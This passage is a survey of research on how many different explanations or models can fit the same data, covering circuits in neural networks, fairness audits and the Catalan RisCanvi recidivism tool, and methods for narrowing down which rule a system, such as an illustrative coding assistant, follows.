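Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests leave only one explanation. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, which computed XOR perfectly. They searched for explanations in two ways:

1. Starting with circuits, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for every consistent way to label the neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or".
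2. Starting with algorithms, they took two methods of computing XOR and looked for every group of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps with perfect interchange accuracy.

Nothing they looked for turned out to be unique:

| Part of the explanation | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits made no errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Each circuit had 535.8 on average |
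| The algorithm | Both of the tested algorithms fitted perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | The two algorithms had 159 perfect locations between them |

The researchers then repeated the search with other networks. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search excluded the largest circuits. The median number of perfect locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm.

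Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had many, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### What the surviving explanations have in common

The largest of these numbers make the uncertainty look greater than it is. The search can label a neuron as a gate if any cutoff splits the neuron's values into "on" and "off" in a way that matches that gate. In one XOR network, the same neuron counted as "not both" with one cutoff and as "neither" with another.

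Of the 56 XOR formulas Méloux and colleagues tested on this network, only four passed the interchange test. Two of the four are the same computation with "on" and "off" swapped in the intermediate steps, and the other two add a redundant check. All four compute whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is on. The 24 interpretations listed for one of the network's circuits use the negations of those conditions, with one first-layer neuron for "not both" and one for "neither". None of the listed explanations starts with "x without y".

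The search therefore revealed quite a lot about how this network computes XOR, even though it left more than one possible formula. In the basic experiment, an average of only 2.7 algorithms per network passed the test.

### Would stricter tests leave only one explanation?

Further interventions can sometimes settle which rule a system follows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two nodes, P and Q, and turns its output on if either node is on. Three circuits match this behavior perfectly: P alone, Q alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between P and Q. But if researchers force P on while the input is off, the output turns on, which the Q-only circuit fails to predict. Forcing Q on rules out the P-only circuit in the same way, so only the full circuit remains.

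Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that pass them all. But it is hard to find interventions that separate the candidates, and doing so in large networks remains an open problem. Interchange tests alone are often not enough. In the XOR network, for example, they yielded 159 perfect locations.

Testing on more inputs cannot help with XOR, which has only four possible cases. Méloux and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the inputs during training. The average number of perfect circuits fell from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

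Another proposal is to accept only simple mappings between neurons and algorithms. Some restriction is essential, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it if the mapping can be complicated enough.

Their experiments included language models with random, untrained weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ana gave a coat to" with the right name. Untrained models cannot do this, yet with a complicated mapping they matched an algorithm for the task with 100% interchange accuracy. Presumably the mapping, rather than the model, was carrying out the algorithm. Linear mappings were more informative, because their accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

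New inputs also helped expose false matches. In a further test, a mapping learned from sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names.

Simple mappings therefore exclude some false explanations, but Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument that networks store information linearly. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The mappings in the XOR network were already very simple, because each step of the algorithm corresponded to a group of neurons.

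### Evidence from language models

Language models can also have several circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in GPT-2, an early language model. They searched repeatedly for circuits, each time penalizing connections that earlier circuits had used. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections. That is about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share. A set of 20 accurate circuits shared only 11 connections.

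Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit is *the* mechanism for a task. But some connections matter more than others. Three connections alone were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model hardly affected its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it from 100% to about 31%. Removing connections one at a time would not have shown how much the model depended on them.

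*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar concentration in four models with up to four billion parameters. Disrupting about 20 of the most important connections destroyed most of the behaviour under study. A model can therefore have many sufficient circuits and still depend heavily on a small set of connections.

Having several circuits may be harmless if they all perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models of different sizes. Each model had to predict the next word after a series of words had begun to repeat. Circuits extracted with rare words looked different from those extracted with common words, but the connections specific to one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least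 99% of the circuits' performance. The structural differences seem to come mainly from the search program, which must choose among interchangeable connections.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair. The tests correctly detected two mechanisms. Most studies would miss such a difference because standard methods return only one circuit per task, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out.

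Neurons can also affect a decision without representing what the investigator is looking for. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Switching them off reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the values hardly varied between questions. The 27% reduction therefore does not show that these neurons store the answer. Similarly, if switching off some neurons stopped the coding assistant from refusing deletions, those neurons would not necessarily represent deletion.

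In another experiment, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on two-step questions in three models. Changing all 12 neurons altered the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, changing either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to alter the answer.

### When do two networks work in the same way?

Since many explanations may describe the same computation, it would help to have a test for equivalence. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their method compares two networks without first finding an interpretation of either:

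1. Create variants of each network by changing components that do not contribute to the behaviour. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether each network's internal values are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network.
3. Repeat this many times and calculate the share p of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer.

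If the two networks work in the same way, p should be about 50%. The final score is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the network's own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

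On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier findings that they use different circuits. Within GPT-2, predicting closing brackets or the end of a sentence resembled identifying parts of speech more than predicting words in general did.

The method avoids counting every relabelling as a new explanation, but using it requires knowing which components do not contribute to the behaviour, which is difficult to establish if several circuits are possible. The method also compares how systems compute an answer, which is a narrower question than which rule they follow. If an investigator built a network that follows "refuse if B" and compared it with the coding assistant, a low score would not exclude this rule, because the assistant might compute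 it differently.

### Which rules can internal evidence exclude?

Suppose the assistant has two internal nodes: P is on when a command deletes something, and Q is on when the user has not confirmed it. Both nodes are on during every refusal in the log and off otherwise. An investigator replays a refused command and switches off one node at a time:

| Assistant's rule | Only P switched off | Only Q switched off |
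|---|---|---|
| "Refuse if B" | allow | refuse |
| "Refuse if C" | refuse | allow |
| "Refuse if B and C" | allow | allow |
| "Refuse if B" together with "refuse if C" | refuse | refuse |

All four rules fit the log, but each gives a different pattern of results here. Switching off Q imitates a confirmed deletion, although no user has ever issued one.

To interpret the results fully, the investigator must know what P and Q represent. The investigator cannot learn this from the log, because the two nodes always turn on together there. If only one node affects the decision, the investigator can exclude the last two rules in the table but cannot tell "refuse if B" from "refuse if C". Running a copy of the assistant on a confirmed deletion would show which node detects deletions, but the copy's decision alone would distinguish these two rules.

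Redundancy makes the test less reliable. If the assistant follows "refuse if B and C" but has a backup for each node, it will keep refusing when the investigator switches off P or Q. The results will then wrongly suggest that it follows the last rule in the table. A change in the decision shows that a node matters, but a node can also matter when the decision stays the same, because another part of the network may have the same information.

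## What can an audit establish when many models would pass?

An auditor can often measure a property of a system without finding out which rule the system follows, because different rules can share that property. But a good result on the tested cases does not guarantee a good result on others, and it does not rule out that the developer could have used a better model.

### Three questions for an auditor

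Suppose a standard requires the coding assistant to carry out at least 95% of the commands that users confirm. An auditor could ask three questions about it:

- *Does the assistant meet the standard on the tested cases?* The auditor needs only the assistant's decisions on those cases. In the log, it carried out every confirmed command, so it passes.
- *Does it meet the standard on other cases?* The auditor needs a random sample of the commands that users will issue, or a justified assumption about which rules are possible. The log contains no confirmed deletions, and an assistant that follows "refuse if B" would refuse them all.
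- *Was a better model available?* The auditor needs a search through the alternatives. If the assistant does follow "refuse if B", then "refuse if B and C" would have fitted the log equally well and carried out every confirmed command.

### Auditing by queries

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied how an auditor can measure a property with few queries. Their example is a lender whose model the auditor can question but not inspect. The property is the demographic parity gap, here the difference in approval rates between two groups. The auditor knows which class the model belongs to and what the population of applicants looks like, and proceeds as follows:

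1. Start with every model in the class.
2. Submit a case and observe the decision.
3. Discard every model that would have decided differently.
4. Repeat until the highest and lowest gaps among the remaining models differ by at most 2ε, then report the midpoint.

The lender's model is always among the remaining models, so the reported gap is within ε of the true gap. The remaining models may still disagree about many applicants.

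If V is the set of remaining models, the number of further queries that the auditor may need is

Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε, and otherwise 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to case x)

The auditor picks the case x that would leave the least work after its least helpful answer y. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method has a better worst case. Computing the best query is impractical for large classes, so they also offer a faster randomized method that may need somewhat more queries.

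In the file-command example, suppose the auditor wants to know how much more often the assistant refuses commands outside the project than inside it, counting all eight kinds of command equally. Among the nine functions that fit the log and need no negation, this gap is 0, 25 or 50 percentage points. If the auditor accepts an error of up to 12.5 points, two queries about confirmed deletions are always enough to estimate the gap. Three functions are still possible after those queries, and identifying the exact one could take four queries rather than two.

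The auditor would need no queries if they knew that the assistant followed one of the three one-rule candidates. None of the three uses feature A, so the gap is zero under all of them. The auditor could certify this result without knowing what the assistant does with a confirmed deletion.

This reduction in queries depends on the assumed class of rules. If rules with negation are also possible, 16 functions fit the log, their gaps range from −50 to 50 points, and the auditor needs three queries. An auditor who wrongly excluded negation could stop too early and report a gap that is off by more than the stated margin.

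Random sampling avoids this assumption. It takes about 1/ε² queries per group for a margin of ε, so halving the margin takes four times as many. But it measures only the current model. In Yan and Zhang's example, the auditor has sampled half of a group, and a later model that gives the same answers on that half could still change the gap by up to 50 points. Their own method also covers later models that belong to the same class and give the same answers to the auditor's queries.

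### Auditing language models

Nobody can list every model consistent with a large language model's answers, so Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) use smaller language models as stand-ins in *Audit Me If You Can*. They train two stand-ins to match the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible fairness gap and one with the smallest. They then query the audited model with the texts on which the two stand-ins' answers differ most.

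The gap here is a difference in ranking quality. For a hate speech detector, ranking quality is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, and the gap is the difference in this probability between two groups. The researchers audited a detector that they had deliberately biased and GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's professions from biographies. The table compares their method with stratified sampling, which draws random cases from each group:

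| Audited model | Target error | Queries, new method | Queries, stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving was largest for the biased detector at the stricter target, and small for GPT-4.1-mini at the looser one.

These figures show when the average error fell below the target, which the researchers could check because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would see only the interval between the two stand-ins. That interval is certain to contain the true gap only if some stand-in can imitate the audited model closely enough, which is not guaranteed for GPT-4.1-mini.

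*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that an auditor who measures differences between groups without learning the whole model still needs more queries as the complexity of the possible comparisons grows.

### When the model changes after the audit

Companies update their models, sometimes replacing one type with another. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that Yan and Zhang's guarantee is too restrictive for such updates. A company that must continue to give the same answers to all the auditor's queries may have to keep almost the same model.

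In their alternative, the auditor doesn't need to know the original model's class. The company provides random cases with the model's decisions, and later tells the auditor which class F the new model will come from. In *weak auditing*, the auditor looks for one model in F with the same gap as the original. In *strong auditing*, the auditor looks for all of them. They form the *prospect class*:

P = { f in F : |μ(f) − μ(f\*)| ≤ ε }

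Here μ is the audited property, and f\* is the model in F whose gap is closest to the original's. The definition resembles that of a Rashomon set but compares the audited property instead of the loss, so a prospect class can include very inaccurate models. For example, a model that approves everyone has a gap of zero.

The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how flexible F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases the class can label in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu introduce the *SP dimension* (for "statistical parity", another name for demographic parity), which is meant to count only labellings that treat the two groups differently.

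The paper's example uses straight lines to separate points on a plane. Lines can label three suitably placed points in all 2³ = 8 ways, so the VC dimension is 3. If two points belong to one group and the third to the other, the gap between the groups can be only −100%, −50%, 0, 50% or 100%. These five outcomes give an SP dimension of log₂ 5, or about 2.3. The formal definition is less clear, because as printed it counts all eight labellings separately.

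Ajarra and Basu prove that weak auditing is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite. It requires a number of cases at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε². The SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but they acknowledge that auditing and learning need the same number of cases up to a constant factor. The main gain is therefore allowing the company to change its model rather than greatly reducing the number of cases.

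The researchers tested the method on COMPAS and on student performance data, replacing a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. They checked a sample of possible replacements because they could not check them all. With 1,000 cases, the estimated share of replacements with a matching gap was within half a percentage point of the true share. The reported error for the gap itself is inconsistent. It is below 0.5 points in the text, but 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data in the results table.

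The theory also assumes that the new model will face the same population as the old one. Even if it does, an update can preserve the gap and still change many decisions. If the coding assistant switched from "refuse if B" to "refuse if C", the gap between commands outside and inside the project would stay at zero, but the decision would change for four of the eight kinds of command.

### The case for looking for a fairer model

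A model can pass an audit even though an equally accurate model would have treated people more fairly. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that this possibility puts pressure on developers to look for the fairer model. Their main example is lending in the United States, and the argument has four steps:

1. Under the *disparate impact* doctrine, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate.
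2. A lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults accurately.
3. The defence fails if the lender could reasonably have met the same need as well by less discriminatory means.
4. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity may be such a means, so a lender who doesn't adopt it takes a legal risk.

The third step relies on the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as it stood in 2022. Since then, Executive Order 14281 has made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission joined the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other agencies in no longer enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

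The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Act. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a lawsuit that two organizations filed against this change on October 29. The account comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The change faces at least two suits, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The 2022 argument therefore does not establish a settled duty for US lenders today.

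Part of the argument does not depend on the law. Black and colleagues point out that a lender cannot use accuracy alone to justify rejecting an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. The lender needs another reason for choosing its model.

They also warn against judging fairness by a model's inputs. Two models can make the same predictions from completely different features, so removing a sensitive feature may leave disparities in outcomes unchanged. An auditor who cares about those disparities has to measure them directly.

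### How much fairness varies among good models

Searching for a fairer model is worthwhile only if the good models differ enough. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* measures the difference under very permissive assumptions. As mentioned earlier, the study treats every possible labelling of the records as a separate model. It compares each labelling with the best possible predictor, which gives each person the more likely outcome. If pᵢ is the probability of a positive outcome for person i, changing some of the best predictor's decisions lowers its expected accuracy by

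(1/N) × Σ |2pᵢ − 1|, summed over the people whose decisions change

Changing a decision about an uncertain case reduces expected accuracy very little. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500 and approves 50 fewer people in the second group, an approval gap of 10 percentage points. If 50 rejected applicants in the second group each have a 45% chance of repaying, approving them closes the gap. Each change lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so all 50 lower it by 5 in 1,000, or half a percentage point of accuracy.

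The study's program finds the fairest labelling in a similar way, starting with the changes that reduce accuracy least. The researchers applied it to three data sets: German Credit (1,000 records), Adult (46,443 records on income) and Heritage Health (184,308 records). They estimated the probabilities with logistic regression. Removing the whole gap in positive predictions reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and Heritage Health, and by slightly more than two points on Adult.

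Randomly chosen good models were much less fair than the fairest one at the same tolerance, but trying many of them sometimes helped. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of 40 random models would typically have a gap about 46% smaller than the best predictor's. On Health, random labellings gave little improvement, but random linear models did better.

These results show how much fairness is possible in principle. A developer using a short rule set might not achieve as much, because a labelling doesn't have to follow any simple rule. The program also uses group membership directly, in effect setting a different cutoff for each group, and the researchers note that legal scholars disagree about when this is permissible.

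### A recidivism tool in Catalonia

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) applied such a search to a real system. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases, with 43 features each. They trained models on releases from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019.

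The models add up whole-number points for each feature, and the points can never reward a worse record or penalize progress in rehabilitation. The researchers ran an optimization program ten times to find accurate models. For each of these, they then searched for models with training loss within one percentage point of the original's and smaller differences in error rates by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models.

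On the test data, the search reduced the largest difference in error rates to about five percentage points. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the models' average gaps on the test data before the search were already only 2.5 points for false positives (people wrongly predicted to return) and 5.9 points for false negatives (people wrongly predicted not to). On the training data, those average gaps were 30.1 and 15.7 points. A model's fairness on one set of cases can therefore be a poor guide to its fairness on another.

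Two randomly chosen models from the 78 agreed on 91% of predictions. Singh and Castillo also prove a lower limit on this agreement. For a large collection of models with an average error rate of L, it is approximately

agreement ≥ 1 − 2L(1 − L)

An error rate of 35%, roughly that of the models from before the fairness search, would guarantee only about 54% agreement among the 78 models. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

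Singh and Castillo conclude that having many good models did not cause severe disagreement in this case. But the 78 models gave conflicting predictions for about 30% of people, which is close to the 29% ambiguity of the COMPAS rule lists at the same tolerance. The search did not find every good model, so the true share may be above 30%.

To resolve these conflicts, the researchers propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table shows the results on the test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who returned to prison and for those who did not. CatBoost is a more complex model that an outside audit had recommended:

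| Model | Balanced accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Largest gap, false positives | Largest gap, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Point-based models before the fairness search | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

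Compared with the point-based models from before the search, the lowest-score policy wrongly labels far fewer people as likely to return, but it misses almost twice as many who do return. Balanced accuracy gives these two errors equal weight, which is a value judgement. The policy's ordinary accuracy of 71.2% is little evidence that the policy predicts well, because predicting that nobody returns would be about 71% accurate.

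The study gives good evidence that better models than RisCanvi were available, since the researchers found some. Showing that no better model exists would be much harder. The optimization program can in principle prove that a model is the best in its class, or put a bound on how much better another could be, but it reached its time limit without proving that any of these models was the best. The study covers only point-based models from one prison system, and it tests predictions rather than the decisions that staff make with them.

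### Safeguards for choosing a model

Developers can deliberately choose an equally accurate model, or an explanation of it, that serves their own interests. To make such choices easier to detect, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, recommend several safeguards:

- registering the model search in advance, including which models the developer will try and how it will choose among them
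- proof that the model came from the stated training process
- analyses of how the results change under other reasonable modelling choices
- evaluation on several measures instead of one
- public commitment to numbered versions of a model

Black and colleagues propose that developers also write down a *meta-rule*, a list of requirements beyond accuracy with a reason for each. For a loan model, it might require 95% accuracy, features drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across groups. The developer should also record how much money, staff and data were available for the search, so that an auditor can judge whether it was reasonably thorough.

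If several models meet all the requirements, the developer can take a majority vote among them, pick one at random for each decision, or pick one at random and use it for everyone. A majority vote suits a public authority that must treat people consistently. Black and colleagues see an advantage in private lenders each picking their own model at random, because an applicant rejected by one lender might then succeed with another.

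## How can the candidate rules be narrowed down?

The most reliable way to narrow down the candidate rules is to obtain cases on which they disagree, by testing the system, choosing what an expert demonstrates, or collecting records of violations. Preferring the shortest rule also leaves fewer candidates, but it adds no evidence, and which rule is shortest depends on the features available to the analyst. Editing accurate models until their predictions agree can improve the predictions, but it does not show which rule a system follows.

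### When is the shortest rule the best choice?

Three one-rule candidates fit the coding assistant's log: "refuse if B" (deletions), "refuse if C" (unconfirmed commands) and "refuse if B and C" (unconfirmed deletions). The third has two conditions and the others have one, so it ranks last under a preference for fewer conditions.

This ranking changes if the analyst's software has a ready-made feature D for "unconfirmed deletion". The third candidate then becomes "refuse if D", which has one condition. If the software instead sorts commands into separate categories for unconfirmed deletions, confirmed deletions and other unconfirmed commands, the third candidate needs one category and each of the others needs two.

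| Candidate | Conditions with B and C | Conditions with B, C and D | Conditions with separate categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse if B" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Refuse if C" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Refuse if B and C" | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The log and the three functions are the same in every column. Only the vocabulary differs.

A preference for short rules is justified if the analyst knows enough about how the rule was made to expect a short one. If a designer wrote the assistant's rule by hand in a settings file with one line per feature, rules that take few lines in that file are more likely. If the assistant learned its rule from examples, the analyst has much less reason to prefer short rules, because nobody knows in advance which features it learned.

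Simplicity can also protect against rules that fit by luck. A rule that is wrong on 2% of commands has a 13% chance of matching 100 log entries perfectly. Among 1,000 such rules, about 130 would match by luck, but among ten, about one would. The protection comes from having few candidates and choosing them before looking at the data, so any ten rules chosen that way would give the same protection, however long they were.

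If the candidate rules always produce the same decisions, choosing the shortest is harmless and makes the result easier to read. But if they produce different decisions on unseen cases and the analyst knows nothing about the rule's origin, preferring the shortest is only a convention.

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that revises the safety rules of AI agents and uses simplicity in two places. A logic solver looks for the smallest combination of features that separates missed violations from false alarms. The program then ranks the revised rule sets mainly by accuracy and uses the number of rules only to break ties.

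The paper's example shows how a strict preference for simplicity can go wrong. It has one missed violation, a script that reads credentials and contacts an outside host, and two false alarms, harmless scripts that do neither. According to the paper, the solver returns "reads credentials and contacts an outside host". But either feature alone would separate the three scripts, so the smallest combination has only one feature. The longer rule is probably better, because each action is normally harmless and the danger comes from combining them, as Ma and colleagues explain.

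### Asking where the candidates disagree

A tester can separate the assistant's three one-rule candidates with at most two commands. The tester first submits a confirmed deletion on a disposable copy of the files. If the assistant refuses, it follows "refuse if B". If it carries out the deletion, the tester submits an unconfirmed command that deletes nothing. Refusing this second command indicates "refuse if C", while carrying it out indicates "refuse if B and C".

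Telling the nine candidates without negation apart takes at most four queries. For confirmed deletions, the tester first tries one outside the project. If the assistant allows it, the tester can skip trying one inside, because every remaining candidate allows that too. If the assistant refuses, the tester also needs to try one inside. The same procedure works for unconfirmed commands that delete nothing. If the nine candidates are equally likely, the two parts together take 3.3 queries on average. No method can guarantee fewer than four, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight candidates.

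Excluding negation saves little here. With negation allowed, 16 functions fit the log, and the tester can identify the right one by trying each of the four missing kinds of command. Excluding it can also mislead the tester. If the assistant refuses confirmed deletions only inside the project, the tester will see it allow one outside and wrongly conclude that it allows them all.

As in Yan and Zhang's audits, each answer eliminates the candidates that predicted the opposite. But a tester who wants to identify the rule chooses the case that divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, and stops only when one is left or the rest give the same answer on every available case. If there are too many candidates to list, the tester can use a sample of them.

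Machine learning researchers call a version of this method "query by committee", after a 1992 paper by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. If every query divides the candidates in half, ten queries are enough to narrow 1,000 candidates to one. Some collections are much harder to divide. If each of 1,000 candidates forbids access to only one file, and each file is different, a query about one file usually eliminates only one candidate, and the tester may need 999 queries.

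Disagreement among the candidates cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If the assistant also refuses commands on very large files and no candidate mentions file size, the tester has no reason to try a large file. Testing a few randomly chosen commands would offer some protection against this.

Testing the assistant reveals only what it does. To learn about the intended constraint, the tester would have to ask the designer what should happen in the same cases.

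### Choosing which task an expert demonstrates

In many robotics problems, an observer cannot ask whether a particular state is forbidden but can choose the task that an expert demonstrates. In the earlier 3-by-3 grid, a single trip between the bottom corners settled what repeated trips over the top row could not. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents a program that looks for such informative tasks:

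1. The program finds the points where a demonstrated path presses against an unknown obstacle. At these points, the expert could have shortened the path if the obstacle had not been there, so the path also reveals the direction of the obstacle's edge.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint everywhere and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.
3. It draws several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
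4. It chooses starts and goals for which the shortest safe path should press against the obstacle near that point.
5. It adds the expert's new demonstrations to the data and repeats the process.

The researchers compared this method with choosing starts and goals at random. They sampled points throughout the space and counted how many each method wrongly classified as safe or unsafe. These are four of the results:

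| Simulated system | Obstacle | Errors, chosen tasks | Errors, random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | curved, third of three shapes | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadcopter | hourglass | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Point moving in three dimensions | three overlapping ellipsoids | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Point moving in two dimensions | rectangle | 2.4% | 3.1% |

Chosen tasks gave fewer errors in all nine simulated tests with published accuracies, mainly because they located the obstacles' edges better. The advantage was small for the rectangle. The experts were programs that found locally optimal paths, and the learner knew how the system moved and what the expert was minimizing. The paper also includes images showing that the method worked better on a real robot arm, but it gives no accuracy figures for that test.

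No choice of task can separate candidates that predict the same behaviour in every task. In the 5-by-5 grid described earlier, three candidates would remain whatever tasks the expert performed.

### When new data adds good models

More data can also increase the number of good models. In the earlier error-free log of 100 commands, "refuse if A and B" is wrong about the two deletions inside the project, so its 2% error rate exceeds a tolerance of 1%. If users then issue 100 harmless commands that every candidate classifies correctly, its error rate falls to 1% and it enters the Rashomon set, along with the two other rules that make the same mistakes. If the 100 new commands were instead unconfirmed deletions inside the project, these rules would be far outside the tolerance.

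In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two data sets that differ in one record. If every good model does at least as well on the second version of the record as on the first, every model that meets the cutoff on the first data set also meets it on the second. Replacing a record with an easier one can therefore enlarge the Rashomon set but cannot shrink it.

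The result holds only if both data sets have the same cutoff. This explains why it seems to contradict the earlier finding that noise enlarges Rashomon sets. There, the cutoff rose with the loss of the best model, so a noisier data set also had a looser cutoff.

The researchers then tested how the choice of new data affects ambiguity. They started with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labelled records from a US income survey and added 100 at a time, up to five times. Some strategies for choosing records were standard, such as picking them at random or picking those on which the predictions of a committee of 100 models differed most. They also designed two strategies, one that picks records for which every model in the committee makes low-confidence predictions and one that picks records for which every model makes high-confidence ones.

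The second new strategy was consistently among those with the highest ambiguity, and the first was among those with the lowest, although accuracy was similar. This fits the theorem, because records that every model classifies with high confidence are usually easy. After one addition, the average correlation between class overlap and ambiguity was −0.73 to −0.84 for logistic regression, depending on the starting size, but only −0.21 to −0.41 for random forests. After five additions, it was close to zero for some of the random forests. These results only compare strategies with one another, so they do not show that any strategy raised ambiguity above its starting level.

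Filling gaps in existing records can matter as much as adding new records. In another experiment, ambiguity varied from 14% to 24% depending on how missing values were estimated.

Ambiguity can fall without bringing an investigator closer to identifying the rule. A record about which every model is unsure may have an essentially random outcome. Such a record makes all the models look worse, so fewer meet a fixed cutoff, but it may do little to show which one is right. Cases where the candidates confidently predict different answers are more useful for identifying the rule.

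### Learning from recorded violations

A recorded violation is more direct evidence of a constraint than an option an expert did not choose, and it can be interpreted without knowing the expert's reward. If a reviewer correctly labels a confirmed deletion as a violation, neither "refuse if C" nor "refuse if B and C" can be the intended constraint.

Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, used this kind of evidence to learn rules about collision risks on airport runways. They combined 300 incident and crash reports with images of routine traffic. Their program works as follows:

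1. A language model converts each report into logical facts, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway. A model that can interpret images does the same for the routine traffic.
2. A logic solver pairs each report with a routine scene and looks for rules that flag the incident but not the routine scene. If it finds none, the program discards the pair.
3. The program combines the remaining pairs one at a time. It keeps a new pair only if the solver can still find rules that classify everything perfectly. Otherwise, it removes examples from the new pair until the solver succeeds, or discards the pair.
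4. The program drops any rule that explains fewer than 20% as many incidents as the best-supported rule.

The result was 15 rules. One of them flags an aircraft that crosses a runway while another is landing on it.

The researchers tested the rules on 38 new scenarios, 28 of them real, with 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples. The rules detected 88.6% of the dangerous examples and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of dangerous examples detected (recall), was 94.0%. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly scored 70.4%, and running the solver once on all the extracted facts gave 50.8%. With only ten reports, the full method scored 52.5%, mostly because it missed more dangerous examples.

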